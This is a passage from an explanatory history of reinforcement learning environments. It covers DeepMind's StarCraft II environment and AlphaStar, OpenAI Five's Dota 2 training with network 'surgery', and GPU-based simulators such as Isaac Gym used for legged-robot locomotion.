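Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind announced a partnership with Blizzard on 4 November 2016. *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, 2016) said that the environment would be available "next year". *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017) announced the release on 9 August 2017.

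By the first announcement, DeepMind and Blizzard had an interface for controlling individual units and another that produced simplified images. The release added a Linux version of the game, recordings of human games, practice tasks and the results of the first experiments. It left out ordinary colour images, which the companies postponed. DeepMind later dated the joint work to 2016 and 2017, so it took at most about 20 months. The accompanying paper has 25 authors, 18 from DeepMind and seven from Blizzard.

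The environment has three parts. Blizzard supplied a Linux build of the game, which suits large computing clusters because it runs without a display. Blizzard also wrote the programming interface, which starts games, reports what is happening and accepts orders. DeepMind wrote PySC2, a Python layer that turns this interface into a reinforcement learning environment. Other skilled programmers could have written something like PySC2, but only Blizzard could release a new build of the game or recordings from its servers.

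### Feature layers and action functions

PySC2 gives the agent *feature layers* instead of the picture that a person sees. These are stacks of small grids, and each grid records one property, such as the height of the ground, the type of unit or its remaining health. One stack covers the whole map coarsely and another covers the area on screen. The view is from directly above, so a unit has the same size wherever it stands. DeepMind's staff tried playing this way and found that 64 by 64 squares were enough to select and control small units. The layers spare the network much of the work of recognising objects, but the agent still has to move the camera and scout.

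Actions imitate human mouse and keyboard input, with several key presses combined into one function. To send soldiers somewhere, an agent calls `move_screen` with two arguments, a point on the screen and whether the soldiers should finish their current order first. There are about 300 such functions and 13 types of argument.

Selecting units with a rectangle shows how quickly the choices multiply. On a screen of 84 by 84 squares, each of the two corners can be any of 7,056 points. The player can also either replace the current selection or add to it. This gives 2 × 7,056², or about 100 million possibilities, for a single function. A network cannot have a separate output for each, so it breaks the choice into parts:

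π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) × π(a¹ | a⁰, s) × π(a² | a⁰, a¹, s) × …

Here a⁰ is the function and a¹, a² and so on are its arguments. The network first chooses what to do and then, based on that choice, where to do it. DeepMind's first reinforcement learning agents simplified this further by choosing every part independently. An agent that picks each coordinate separately needs only 2 + 4 × 84 = 338 probabilities for the arguments of a rectangle.

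Vinyals and colleagues offered two kinds of reward. The first, given at the end of the game, is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second follows Blizzard's running score, which rises when players collect resources and falls when they lose units or buildings. Seven mini-games isolate particular skills, such as moving to a marked spot, fighting with a fixed squad or building soldiers from a small base.

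A single copy of the game on a full-size map runs at 200 to 700 frames a second, roughly 9 to 30 times the usual playing speed. The first experiments lasted 600 million steps of eight frames each. One copy would need 79 to 278 days to simulate that many frames, and the 64 parallel threads DeepMind used would reduce this to between one and four days. Simulation speed was therefore a much larger constraint than it had been for DQN on Atari.

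### The first agents could not win a game

DeepMind tested three networks, one adapted from its Atari work. It trained them with A3C, an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of the agent at once, and ran each network 100 times with different settings. The table gives average scores on the mini-games. The learning column shows the best of the three networks, and the last two columns show the scores of a DeepMind games tester and a player from Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league.

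| Mini-game | Random actions | Best learning agent | DeepMind tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and defeat Zerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
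| Build marines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

Vinyals and colleagues described the agents' level as comparable to a novice's. That holds for three of the seven tasks, where the best agent equalled or beat the tester, and roughly for collecting shards. The agents fell far short of that level at building marines, the task closest to the real game. The best of many untrained networks scored 8 on that task, slightly more than any trained agent.

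On the full game, no agent won against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful agent rewarded for winning learned to use the Terran ability to lift buildings into the air, and moved its own out of reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Most agents rewarded with Blizzard's score kept their workers mining and built nothing more.

These failures happened despite the game owner's support, an interface designed for learning and more training steps than DQN had used, so a better environment alone was not enough. The same paper reported a more promising result from networks that DeepMind trained on recordings of 800,000 human games to predict the player's next action. When such a network played the full game, it built more soldiers than any of the reinforcement learning agents built in the mini-game devoted to building them.

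### AlphaStar learns from people first

AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft II program, began with the same kind of imitation. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained its first policies on 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22 percent, then refined those policies on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The policies trained by imitation alone ranked above 84 percent of human players.

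The network takes in a list of up to 512 units and a coarse map. A *transformer*, a type of network that weighs how each item in a list relates to the others, processes the units. An LSTM, a network with a memory, keeps track of earlier events in the game. The network then chooses in turn the type of action, when to act next, which units to use and where to send them. A component called a pointer network selects units directly from the input list, so the agent doesn't need to draw a rectangle around them. The complete network has 139 million weights, but only 55 million are needed to play.

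Reinforcement learning then improved the policy, with the game's final result as the main reward. Human play continued to guide it. A penalty discouraged the policy from moving too far from the imitation policy, and in some games the agent received extra reward for following an opening or a mix of units taken from a recording. Without this guidance, an agent that had learned to fight with ground units would have little reason to try aircraft, because its first clumsy attempts would lose.

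DeepMind measured the value of the human data in a smaller experiment with one map, one pair of races and ten billion steps. The ratings below use an Elo scale, as in chess, with 0 set as the rating of a bot that never acts.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "Very Easy" opponent, for comparison | 418 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
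| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

AlphaStar depended heavily on a static dataset of human play as well as an environment. Without the human data, the agent was still weaker than Blizzard's easiest opponent, though a much longer run might have done better. This dependence contrasts sharply with TD-Gammon, which started from random play.

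DeepMind also introduced a learning rule called the upgoing policy update, or UPGO. Suppose an agent makes a good attack and then throws away its advantage. An ordinary update based on the final result would discourage the attack along with the later mistake. UPGO calculates the return for each step as

G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1), if the next action turned out at least as well as expected

G(t) = r(t) + V(s(t+1)), otherwise

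UPGO replaces what happened after a bad action with the predicted value V. In a test against fixed opponents, adding UPGO raised the agent's win rate from 73 to 82 percent.

### League training

Self-play has a weakness in StarCraft because no single plan beats all the others. An agent that always attacks early may learn to defend against early attacks, then stop defending to build a larger economy, and so become vulnerable to early attacks again. It can repeat this cycle without improving. *Fictitious play*, a remedy from 1951, trains the agent against a mixture of all its earlier versions. But most of those versions are soon easy to beat, so the agent learns nothing from many of the games.

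AlphaStar's league keeps frozen copies of earlier agents and favours the ones that still cause trouble. If P(B) is agent A's chance of beating opponent B, the league chooses B with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(B))ᵖ

where a larger exponent p concentrates more of the games on difficult opponents. Take p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 1 percent of its games against the easiest, 28 percent against the middle one and 71 percent against the hardest.

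The league also trains opponents to find weaknesses. *Main exploiters* play against the current main agents, and *league exploiters* look for strategies that defeat the league as a whole. An exploiter may win with a single trick, without being a good all-round player, and the main agents must then learn to stop that trick. The league periodically resets exploiters to the imitation policy so that they look for new tricks.

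In the smaller experiments, agents trained by ordinary self-play were rated almost as high as those trained on a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents, at 1,519 compared with 1,540. But self-play was much worse at preserving the agents' ability to beat their past versions. Averaged over training, their win rate against their most difficult past version was 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

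The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Each agent used 32 of Google's tensor processing units, which are chips designed for neural networks. Its 16,000 simultaneous games ran on about 4,200 ordinary processor cores, or about 50,000 cores for all 12 agents. The learning program handled around 50,000 steps a second for each agent, or about three a second per game. AlphaStar usually waited about a third of a second of game time between steps, so each game ran at roughly normal playing speed, and the throughput came from running many games at once.

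### The camera and the speed of its clicks

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar in public in January 2019. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported 5–0 wins in December 2018 over two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the same map. MaNa specialised in Protoss, but TLO normally played Zerg.

That version used Blizzard's *raw interface*, which lists all visible units on the map at once, instead of PySC2's feature layers and camera. The fog of war still applied, but a human player would have had to move the camera to see the same information. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues had themselves written that using this interface in comparisons with people counted as "cheating".

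The other objection concerned speed. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa. But an average doesn't show the short bursts of fast, perfectly aimed commands in battle that can decide a game. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, because a version with a camera had reached almost the same rating in its internal tests. However, MaNa beat a prototype of that version in a live match. A reader's comment beneath *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) suggested recording the results separately, as ten wins with the raw interface and one loss with the camera. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and a single game is little evidence of its strength.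 The internal rating was based on games between programs, so it doesn't establish how well those programs would do against people.

The later version had tighter limits. It still received a list of units, but without details of enemy units outside the camera view, and some actions worked only within that view. It could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. In its final online games, it averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, on the game's own counter, compared with 234 to 317 for human players. Its peaks were also lower.

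In DeepMind's tests, using the camera reduced AlphaStar's performance. Lowering the action limit did too, but so did raising it, which may be because the agents then spent their training on perfecting small fights and learned fewer strategies. Even under the new limits, AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person, and it received exact information that people have to estimate, such as the time until an enemy weapon could fire again. TLO judged the conditions fair and said that the agent's control did not feel superhuman. He was not an independent judge, since he was a co-author of the paper, but he had also lost to the earlier version. With the new limits, the objection largely doesn't apply to the later results, but those results don't show how much the raw interface contributed to the ten wins in December 2018.

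### Grandmaster level

The later version of AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had opted in to the experiment. It played all three races on four maps. Blizzard measures skill by matchmaking rating (MMR), which works much like a chess rating.

| Race | Final MMR |
|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 |
| Terran | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 5,835 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and above 99.8 percent of ranked players on the European server, but slightly below TLO's rating of about 6,336. The final agents played only 30 games per race, starting from the ratings of a version from midway through training. Because opponents seldom met AlphaStar twice, the test could not show whether someone could learn to exploit its habits. In *AlphaStar* (2019), a second DeepMind announcement, published that October, MaNa said he could still spot some of the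 agent's weaknesses.

### What was new and what came from Blizzard

AlphaStar introduced the exploiters, the preference for difficult opponents, UPGO and a way of placing information about units onto the map inside the network. Much of the rest came from earlier research: LSTMs (1997), pointer networks (2015), the transformer (2017, two months before the StarCraft II environment) and V-trace (2018), the method AlphaStar used to learn from slightly outdated games. Researchers with the same environment in 2012 would have lacked the last three of these.

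Blizzard provided the game, the Linux build, the interface, the recordings, the online opponents and the formula for calculating the final ratings. Several groups had collected human recordings of Brood War, but there was no central source like Blizzard's servers. Since AlphaStar performed so poorly without human data, the recordings may have been as important as the interface.

Working with the owner also meant accepting changes to the game. Blizzard updated the selection of maps a few weeks before the online test. Instead of retraining its agents, DeepMind used only the four maps that remained from the old selection. BWAPI, by contrast, depended on the memory layout of one old version of Brood War, 1.16.1.

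The first wins over professionals came 16 months after Blizzard and DeepMind released the environment, and the Grandmaster result a little over two years after the release. BWAPI had been available for nearly a decade by then. Better access clearly helped, but in that decade deep reinforcement learning had also gone from a few untested ideas to a working method, and DeepMind used far more computing power than the tournament entrants could have afforded.

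### Work on both games since then

In 2019, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only its surroundings. The original battles were so predictable that agents could win some of them by following a fixed schedule of actions, much as the Brute had in Atari games. A revised version randomises the starting positions and the types of unit. In 2023, DeepMind released AlphaStar Unplugged, a benchmark for agents that learn only from the recorded human games and do not play during training. Other groups have written text interfaces that let language models play.

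Brood War has also remained in use. *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (2018) packaged the game and its bot tools in a software container so researchers could run many copies on different operating systems. *NeuroPAL* (2025) still relies on BWAPI, which it calls the most widely used interface for AI in Brood War. It uses neuroevolution to train bots to manage strategy, making random changes to networks and keeping the ones that play best. To save time, it alternates quick rounds of improvement with longer, more careful evaluations.

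## Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

While DeepMind and Blizzard prepared StarCraft II for learning programs, OpenAI worked on Dota 2, a team game that Valve Corporation released in 2013. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Heroes get stronger by buying items with gold collected from creeps, which are weak computer-controlled soldiers. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Fog of war limits what each team can see, as in StarCraft.

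OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, about 25 months after the project's first learning result. It used mostly existing learning methods, and its environment kept changing during training. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch in the finished environment, which gives a rough measure of how much extra training the changes had required.

### From one hero to five

OpenAI chose Dota 2 partly for convenience. According to Synced (2018), the team surveyed popular games on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Steam, Valve's online shop, and settled on Dota 2, which ran on Linux and had a programming interface. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) mentions that the company had been downloading recordings of expert games since November 2016, so the project had probably begun by then.

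| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2017 | An agent learns to shoot a scripted opponent while staying out of its reach |
| 8 July 2017 | First win, one against one, over a semi-professional tester |
| 11 August 2017 | 2–0 win, one against one, over Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion |
| 23 April 2018 | First version of the five-player system to beat OpenAI's scripted bots |
| 6 June 2018 | The five-player system beats teams of OpenAI and Valve employees |
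| 22–23 August 2018 | Losses to two professional teams at The International, the annual world championship |
| 13 April 2019 | 2–0 win over OG, the reigning world champions |

OpenAI's March 2017 agent beat scripted opponents, but human players confused it. OpenAI then randomised the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat people. When a tester later found a way to win consistently, the team increased the randomisation and he started to lose. By OpenAI's account, changing the environment solved a problem that might have looked like a weakness in the algorithm.

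OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the bot's win over Dendi, five months after the first learned behaviour. In the five-player game, OpenAI's agents took another ten months to reach the level of good amateurs and ten more to match the champions.

### Getting Dota 2 to run in the cloud

OpenAI first had to get Dota 2 running on a rented server. The game stopped with an obscure error message on cloud machines, although it worked on the desktop computer of Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. The same error appeared on the desktop when the team unplugged the monitor, so they configured the cloud machines to behave as if a monitor were attached. Valve did not yet support custom dedicated servers, and without a graphics processor the game had to draw every picture in software, which was very slow. OpenAI therefore wrote code that intercepted the game's drawing commands and discarded nearly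 all of them.

Valve already offered a bot interface, which lets Lua scripts read the visible state of the game and give orders to heroes. The interface hides anything in the fog of war, which should have kept the agent from seeing more than a human player could. However, in its log for 18 August 2018, OpenAI still recorded removing some "cheating" observations.

A Lua script inside a game is hard to connect to a learning program on another machine. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI connected them. OpenAI wrote a helper program in the language Go and used a debugger, a tool for inspecting running software, to load it into the game. The helper acts as a network server, and the learning program calls it through Gym's `step` function.

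On each call, the learning program sends the helper an action and waits for an observation. Meanwhile, the game's Lua script sends the helper the current state and waits for an action. Once the helper has both, it passes the action to the script and the state to the learning program. The game therefore can't run ahead of the agent the way the browser games in Universe did.

OpenAI packaged the game and its server in Docker, a system for running isolated copies of software, so that a machine could run many games and a researcher could start one from anywhere. The Lua script was still somewhat slow because it had to collect the state item by item, so OpenAI worked with Valve to add a function that collects everything at once, which the final system used. Valve had a smaller part in this project than Blizzard had in the StarCraft II project, but outsiders could not easily have made this change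 without Valve.

### Observations and actions

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game contains about 20,000 steps. At each step, every hero's network receives about 16,000 values. Most describe up to 189 units, including each unit's position, speed, attack strength and health over the last 16 steps. The rest cover abilities, items, nearby terrain and a coarse map. When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the network still receives the last known information about it.

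OpenAI left out the screen image because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every frame would have multiplied the computation required. The agent therefore immediately receives information that a person has to click to find. Irpan (2018) pointed out that this makes the heroes' teamwork less surprising, since each network receives data on its teammates' movements and the abilities they have just used, and can infer what they are doing without any messages between them.

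An action has up to four parts: what to do, which unit to target, where to aim within a 9 by 9 grid, and how many frames to delay. The number of combinations is

30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080

but most are meaningless at any given moment. In the games against OG, heroes had between 8,000 and 80,000 valid choices on average, depending on the hero.

OpenAI also let the game run for four frames while the network chose its action. This reduced idle computing time and slowed the agent's reactions to between 167 and 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual signal in laboratory tests. OpenAI (2018) reported an average of 80 milliseconds for the June 2018 version and acknowledged that this was faster than a human.

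Hand-written rules, rather than the network, determined which items to buy, which to keep ready for use and which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier that delivers items. Most of these rules came from the scripted bot that OpenAI had written at the start for comparison. A separate program picked the heroes before each match. It used the network's estimate of each team's chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups and chose the hero with the best guaranteed outcome.

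### A hand-made reward

A reward only for winning would arrive once in 20,000 steps. OpenAI therefore added rewards for events that experienced players consider good or bad. Members of the team who knew the game wrote the list of rewards at the start and adjusted it only slightly afterwards. The table shows a selection.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
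| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

A kill carries a penalty, but it also brings enough gold and experience to make the total reward positive. The program multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. It also subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two teams cannot both gain from cooperating.

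A setting called *team spirit*, written τ, determines how much the heroes share:

reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose a hero gains 500 gold after 20 minutes. The basic reward is 500 × 0.006 × 0.6² = 1.08, and the team average is a fifth of that, or 0.216. With τ at 0.3, the hero receives 0.82 and each teammate 0.06, before the subtraction for the enemy team. OpenAI started with a low τ so that each hero would get a clear signal about its own actions, and raised it to 1 during training.

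In a small experiment, an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost still learned to beat OpenAI's scripted bot consistently, though it needed much more play than with the detailed reward. An agent could therefore learn to play competently without it, but nobody tested whether one could also reach the champions' level.

The randomisation helped with exploration too. Roshan, a monster, was too strong for the early agents, so they learned to stay away and never discovered that they could defeat it once they had improved. OpenAI varied Roshan's health in each training game, from full strength down to almost nothing, so that even weak agents sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also randomly assigned heroes to parts of the map and penalised them for leaving, but a later test showed that this had made little difference.

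### An existing method at a larger scale

OpenAI Five learned with proximal policy optimisation and generalised advantage estimation, both used earlier in the MuJoCo experiments. Each hero had its own copy of the same network, with about 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM. The system played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones, favouring those that could still win. It had no exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league.

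OpenAI had collected 5.8 million recorded games by August 2017 and planned to begin the five-player project by imitating them, but the network started from random weights instead. The only human data used influenced which items heroes carried in the randomised training games. AlphaStar had performed very poorly without human data, but that experiment was much shorter, and Dota 2 is less demanding for each player than StarCraft II because nearly everything depends on a single hero.

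OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2's long games with an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, by giving more weight to distant rewards. With the discount factor γ at 0.9997, a reward loses half its weight after about 2,300 steps, or five minutes of play. The longest half-life in the algorithm's original paper was half a second. Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected such long games to require a new kind of algorithm, perhaps one that sets intermediate goals.

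A signal spread over so many steps is noisy, and OpenAI averaged out the noise with huge batches. Each update used between one and three million steps, compared with 32 for DQN. Irpan called the batch in the 2018 version one of the largest he had seen. Larger batches brought diminishing returns, at least early in training, when eight times as much data per update let the agent reach a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast.

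OpenAI Five's training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation by the time of the match against OG. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. The figure covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30 percent of the cost. Another 30 percent went to the graphics processors that chose actions during the games, 30 percent to the ordinary processors that ran Dota 2, and the rest to overheads. On Atari, emulation had taken only about 2 percent of DQN's training time.

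OpenAI (2019) wrote that achieving this scale was "the bulk of our research effort". It attributed the improvement since the defeats of August 2018 to eight times as much training compute, though the team had also enlarged the network and added observations and actions. Much of the engineering, which is hard to class as work on either environments or algorithms, went into Rapid. This training system can run any Gym environment, and OpenAI also used it for its robotic hand.

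The paper's credits also group the Dota 2 interface with the first agent and the early tests of batch size, under the one-against-one training system. Of its 25 authors, 16 developed that system and 14 developed and trained the five-player system, with five people in both groups.

### How many games ran at once

OpenAI ran each training game at about half its normal speed. This increased total throughput, because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once.

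Berner and colleagues give enough detail about Rerun, the second agent, to estimate how many games that was. At normal speed a game produces 30 / 4 = 7.5 steps a second, so at half speed it produces 3.75. In its first 42 days, Rerun went through 54,000 iterations of 32 updates each, and each update used 983,040 steps:

54,000 × 32 = 1,728,000 updates

42 days / 1,728,000 = 2.1 seconds per update

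983,040 / 2.1 = about 468,000 steps per second

The system used each step between 1.0 and 1.1 times on average, so the games had to supply between 425,000 and 468,000 new steps every second. If each game provided one team's experience, this required

425,000 / 3.75 = 113,000 games, up to 468,000 / 3.75 = 125,000 games

at the same time. But in 80 percent of games, the latest network played on both sides. If the system learned from both teams in those games, an average game supplied 1.8 times as much data, and 63,000 to 69,000 games would have been enough.

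Figures for the first agent make the lower range more plausible. In June 2018 it played 180 years of Dota 2 a day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) specifies that this counts each game once rather than once per hero. At half speed, 180 years a day means about 131,000 simultaneous games. The system had 128,000 processor cores, so it ran roughly one game per core. At the same ratio, Rerun's 51,200 cores would run about 52,000 games.

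Rerun took less than two minutes to process as many steps as a full DQN run. A single copy of the game would have taken 7,000 to 14,000 years to generate the data Rerun used in six weeks.

OpenAI Five needed so many games partly because of its learning algorithm. DQN could train on the same step many times, but in OpenAI's small-scale tests, using each step two or three times made learning about half as fast. At about six times, the agent apparently stopped improving before it could match the scripted bot. Old data also hurt training. At first, the machines running the games sent data only after a game ended, by which time the network had often been updated thousands of times and the data was useless or harmful. The final system sent 34 seconds of play at a time, about once a minute. An algorithm that learned more from each game would have needed a smaller environment system.

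### Surgery on a trained network

During these months of training, Valve updated the game about every two weeks, and professional teams play the latest version. OpenAI was also adding heroes, items, observations and actions that it had left out at the start. Each change could alter the number of network inputs or outputs, and restarting training each time would have been far too expensive.

OpenAI instead transferred the trained weights to a new network, a procedure it called *surgery*. The new network should at first play exactly like the old one. Suppose a unit in the network computes

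y = 2 × health + 3 × mana

where mana is the energy that a hero spends on abilities, and the team wants to add the time until a certain bonus appears. It gives the new input a weight of zero:

y = 2 × health + 3 × mana + 0 × time

When OpenAI added a new input to the network, it set the input's weights to zero, so the output stayed the same and the agent lost no skill. If the new information was useful, training moved the weights away from zero. When OpenAI added a unit inside the network, it gave the unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit had no effect on later layers until training changed those outgoing weights.

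This did not work for the LSTM, which OpenAI doubled in size in August 2018. An LSTM feeds its output back into itself, so random weights would have disturbed the existing units, while zero weights would have left all the new units identical. The team used random values just small enough to cause no noticeable drop in skill.

Adding new actions caused a different problem. Buyback lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. Scripted rules controlled it at first. When OpenAI gave the network control of buyback all at once, the network used it badly, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. The team therefore introduced such changes in a small share of the training games and gradually increased that share. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

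Surgery could rarely remove anything. Inputs that the team no longer wanted stayed in the network, fixed at a constant value.

Berner and colleagues count more than twenty surgeries in ten months. Their table of the successful ones has 15 dated entries, some of which combine several changes. Only one of the 15, the switch to a larger LSTM, did not change the environment. Three followed new versions of the game from Valve, and the other eleven were OpenAI's own additions and corrections to the rules, observations or actions. The last surgery came on 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against OG.

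### Rerun

In May 2019, OpenAI started Rerun from random weights, using the final environment, network design and training code. It stopped the run on 12 July, after 55 days.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | about 10 months | about 2 months |
| Days of training behind the final network | 180 | 55 |
| Compute for updates, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
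| Graphics processors for updates | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |

Rerun used about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI Five did. It won over 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

Rerun's saving of four-fifths came from a combination of the finished environment, a better network and better training settings. Rerun had the large LSTM from the first day, while the original agent had trained with a smaller one for its first two months. OpenAI had also tried out many settings on the original agent as it learned, some of which it had to undo, and Rerun followed a simple schedule based on those lessons. To separate the environment's effect from the other two, OpenAI would have had to train another agent with the final network and settings in the environment of June 2018.

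The surgeries may also have permanently limited the first agent's skill, since it levelled off below Rerun's. But introducing parts of the game gradually sometimes helped. One item, the Divine Rapier, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. The first agent encountered it only after months of training and had no trouble. In Rerun, where it was available from the start, it could cause the agents' skill to decline. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without it, their skill kept improving.

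Berner and colleagues calculate that retraining for two months after each of 20 surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this comparison naive because they would have made fewer changes without surgery.

In this project, at least, OpenAI could not have finished the environment before training the agent. Some items and observations matter only to a strong player, so the team needed a strong agent to find out whether they worked.

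### Seventeen heroes and 42 defeats

OpenAI Five always played a restricted version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and its matches excluded a few items that let a player control several units at once. Earlier versions needed more restrictions. In June 2018, for example, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and no one could become invisible.

In a small test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower in its early stages, which suggested that a larger pool would be feasible. At full scale, however, OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and progress was slower than it needed. Play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG, and OpenAI did not have time to find out why.

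With so few heroes, the champions could not use most of their usual strategies. Two games also provide little evidence that nobody could find a weakness. In 2017, visitors to The International played over 1,000 games against the one-on-one bot and found three reliable ways to beat it. One was to lead a growing crowd of creeps around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell.

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 percent. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had really started. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0 percent. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams won more than once.

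## Simulators on graphics processors and generated worlds

OpenAI Five's games ran on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while its neural network ran on graphics processors. Most deep reinforcement learning systems of the 2010s divided the work this way. From about 2018, researchers began to move the simulators onto graphics processors too, so that one machine could do work that had required a cluster. Others wrote programs that generate new levels and tasks, and by 2024 neural networks could generate playable worlds from video.

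### Keeping the whole loop on one chip

An ordinary processor has a small number of fast cores, each of which can run a different program. A graphics processor has thousands of simpler cores, which work best when they all carry out the same instruction on different numbers. That suits both neural networks and simulations of several thousand identical robots.

When the physics runs on ordinary processor cores and the network runs on a graphics processor, data has to cross between them twice in every step. The ordinary cores compute the motion, observations and rewards and copy them to the graphics processor, where the network picks actions that are then copied back. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) cite a measurement showing that this copying can take up to 50 times as long as the graphics processor's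 own work.

In a 2018 experiment, the chip maker NVIDIA moved the physics calculations to a graphics processor, but the program still copied the results back to the main processor to calculate rewards. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) removed this copying. The simulator keeps the state of every robot in one table in the graphics processor's memory. The reward code and the network read this table directly, and the learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs on the same chip.

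They tested how training time changed with the number of copies on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The times below show how long training took to reach a high score on each task.

| Task | Copies | Training time | Highest throughput, steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 256 → 8,192 | 1,000 s → 100 s | 700,000 |
| Humanoid running | 256 → 4,096 | 10,000 s → 1,000 s | 200,000 |
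| Robot hand turning a cube | 256 → 16,384 | 50,000 s → 3,000 s | 150,000 |

Adding more copies brought diminishing returns. The ant needed 32 times as many copies to learn ten times as fast, and the hand needed 64 times as many to learn about 17 times as fast.

Makoviychuk and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's earlier experiment with the cube-turning hand. OpenAI had used a cluster, with MuJoCo running on 6,144 processor cores alongside eight graphics processors, while Isaac Gym ran on one machine with one A100. With the simpler network, reaching 20 successful rotations in a row took 30 hours in OpenAI's setup and about one hour in Isaac Gym. With a network that had memory, the times were 17 hours and about six hours. The new arrangement does not account for the whole difference, because NVIDIA's researchers were testing their own product, with a different physics engine and a newer generation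 of chip.

### A robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes

Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground, slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. They simulated 4,096 robots on one workstation graphics processor, an RTX A6000. Training took just under 20 minutes for this terrain and less than four for flat ground. Earlier learning-based controllers for difficult terrain had taken 12 to 120 hours to train.

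The terrain consisted of 8-metre squares of increasing difficulty, with the height of stair steps increasing from 5 to 20 centimetres. A robot that walked off its square started its next episode on a harder one, while a robot that covered less than half the distance required by its commanded speed went back to an easier one. The program built all the squares at the start and moved the robots between them, because changing the ground during training would have been awkward.

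The policy also worked on the physical robot, which climbed up and down stairs. The robot's map of the ground was less reliable than the simulated one, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second. Some training runs produced a gait with a dragging leg or an odd body height, and the researchers had to adjust the reward further to get a usable one.

The published settings show where the speed came from. Each robot took 24 steps between updates of the network, at 50 steps per simulated second, and training lasted 1,500 updates:

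24 × 1,500 = 36,000 steps per robot

36,000 / 50 = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes of simulated time per robot

4,096 × 12 minutes = about 34 days of simulated time in total

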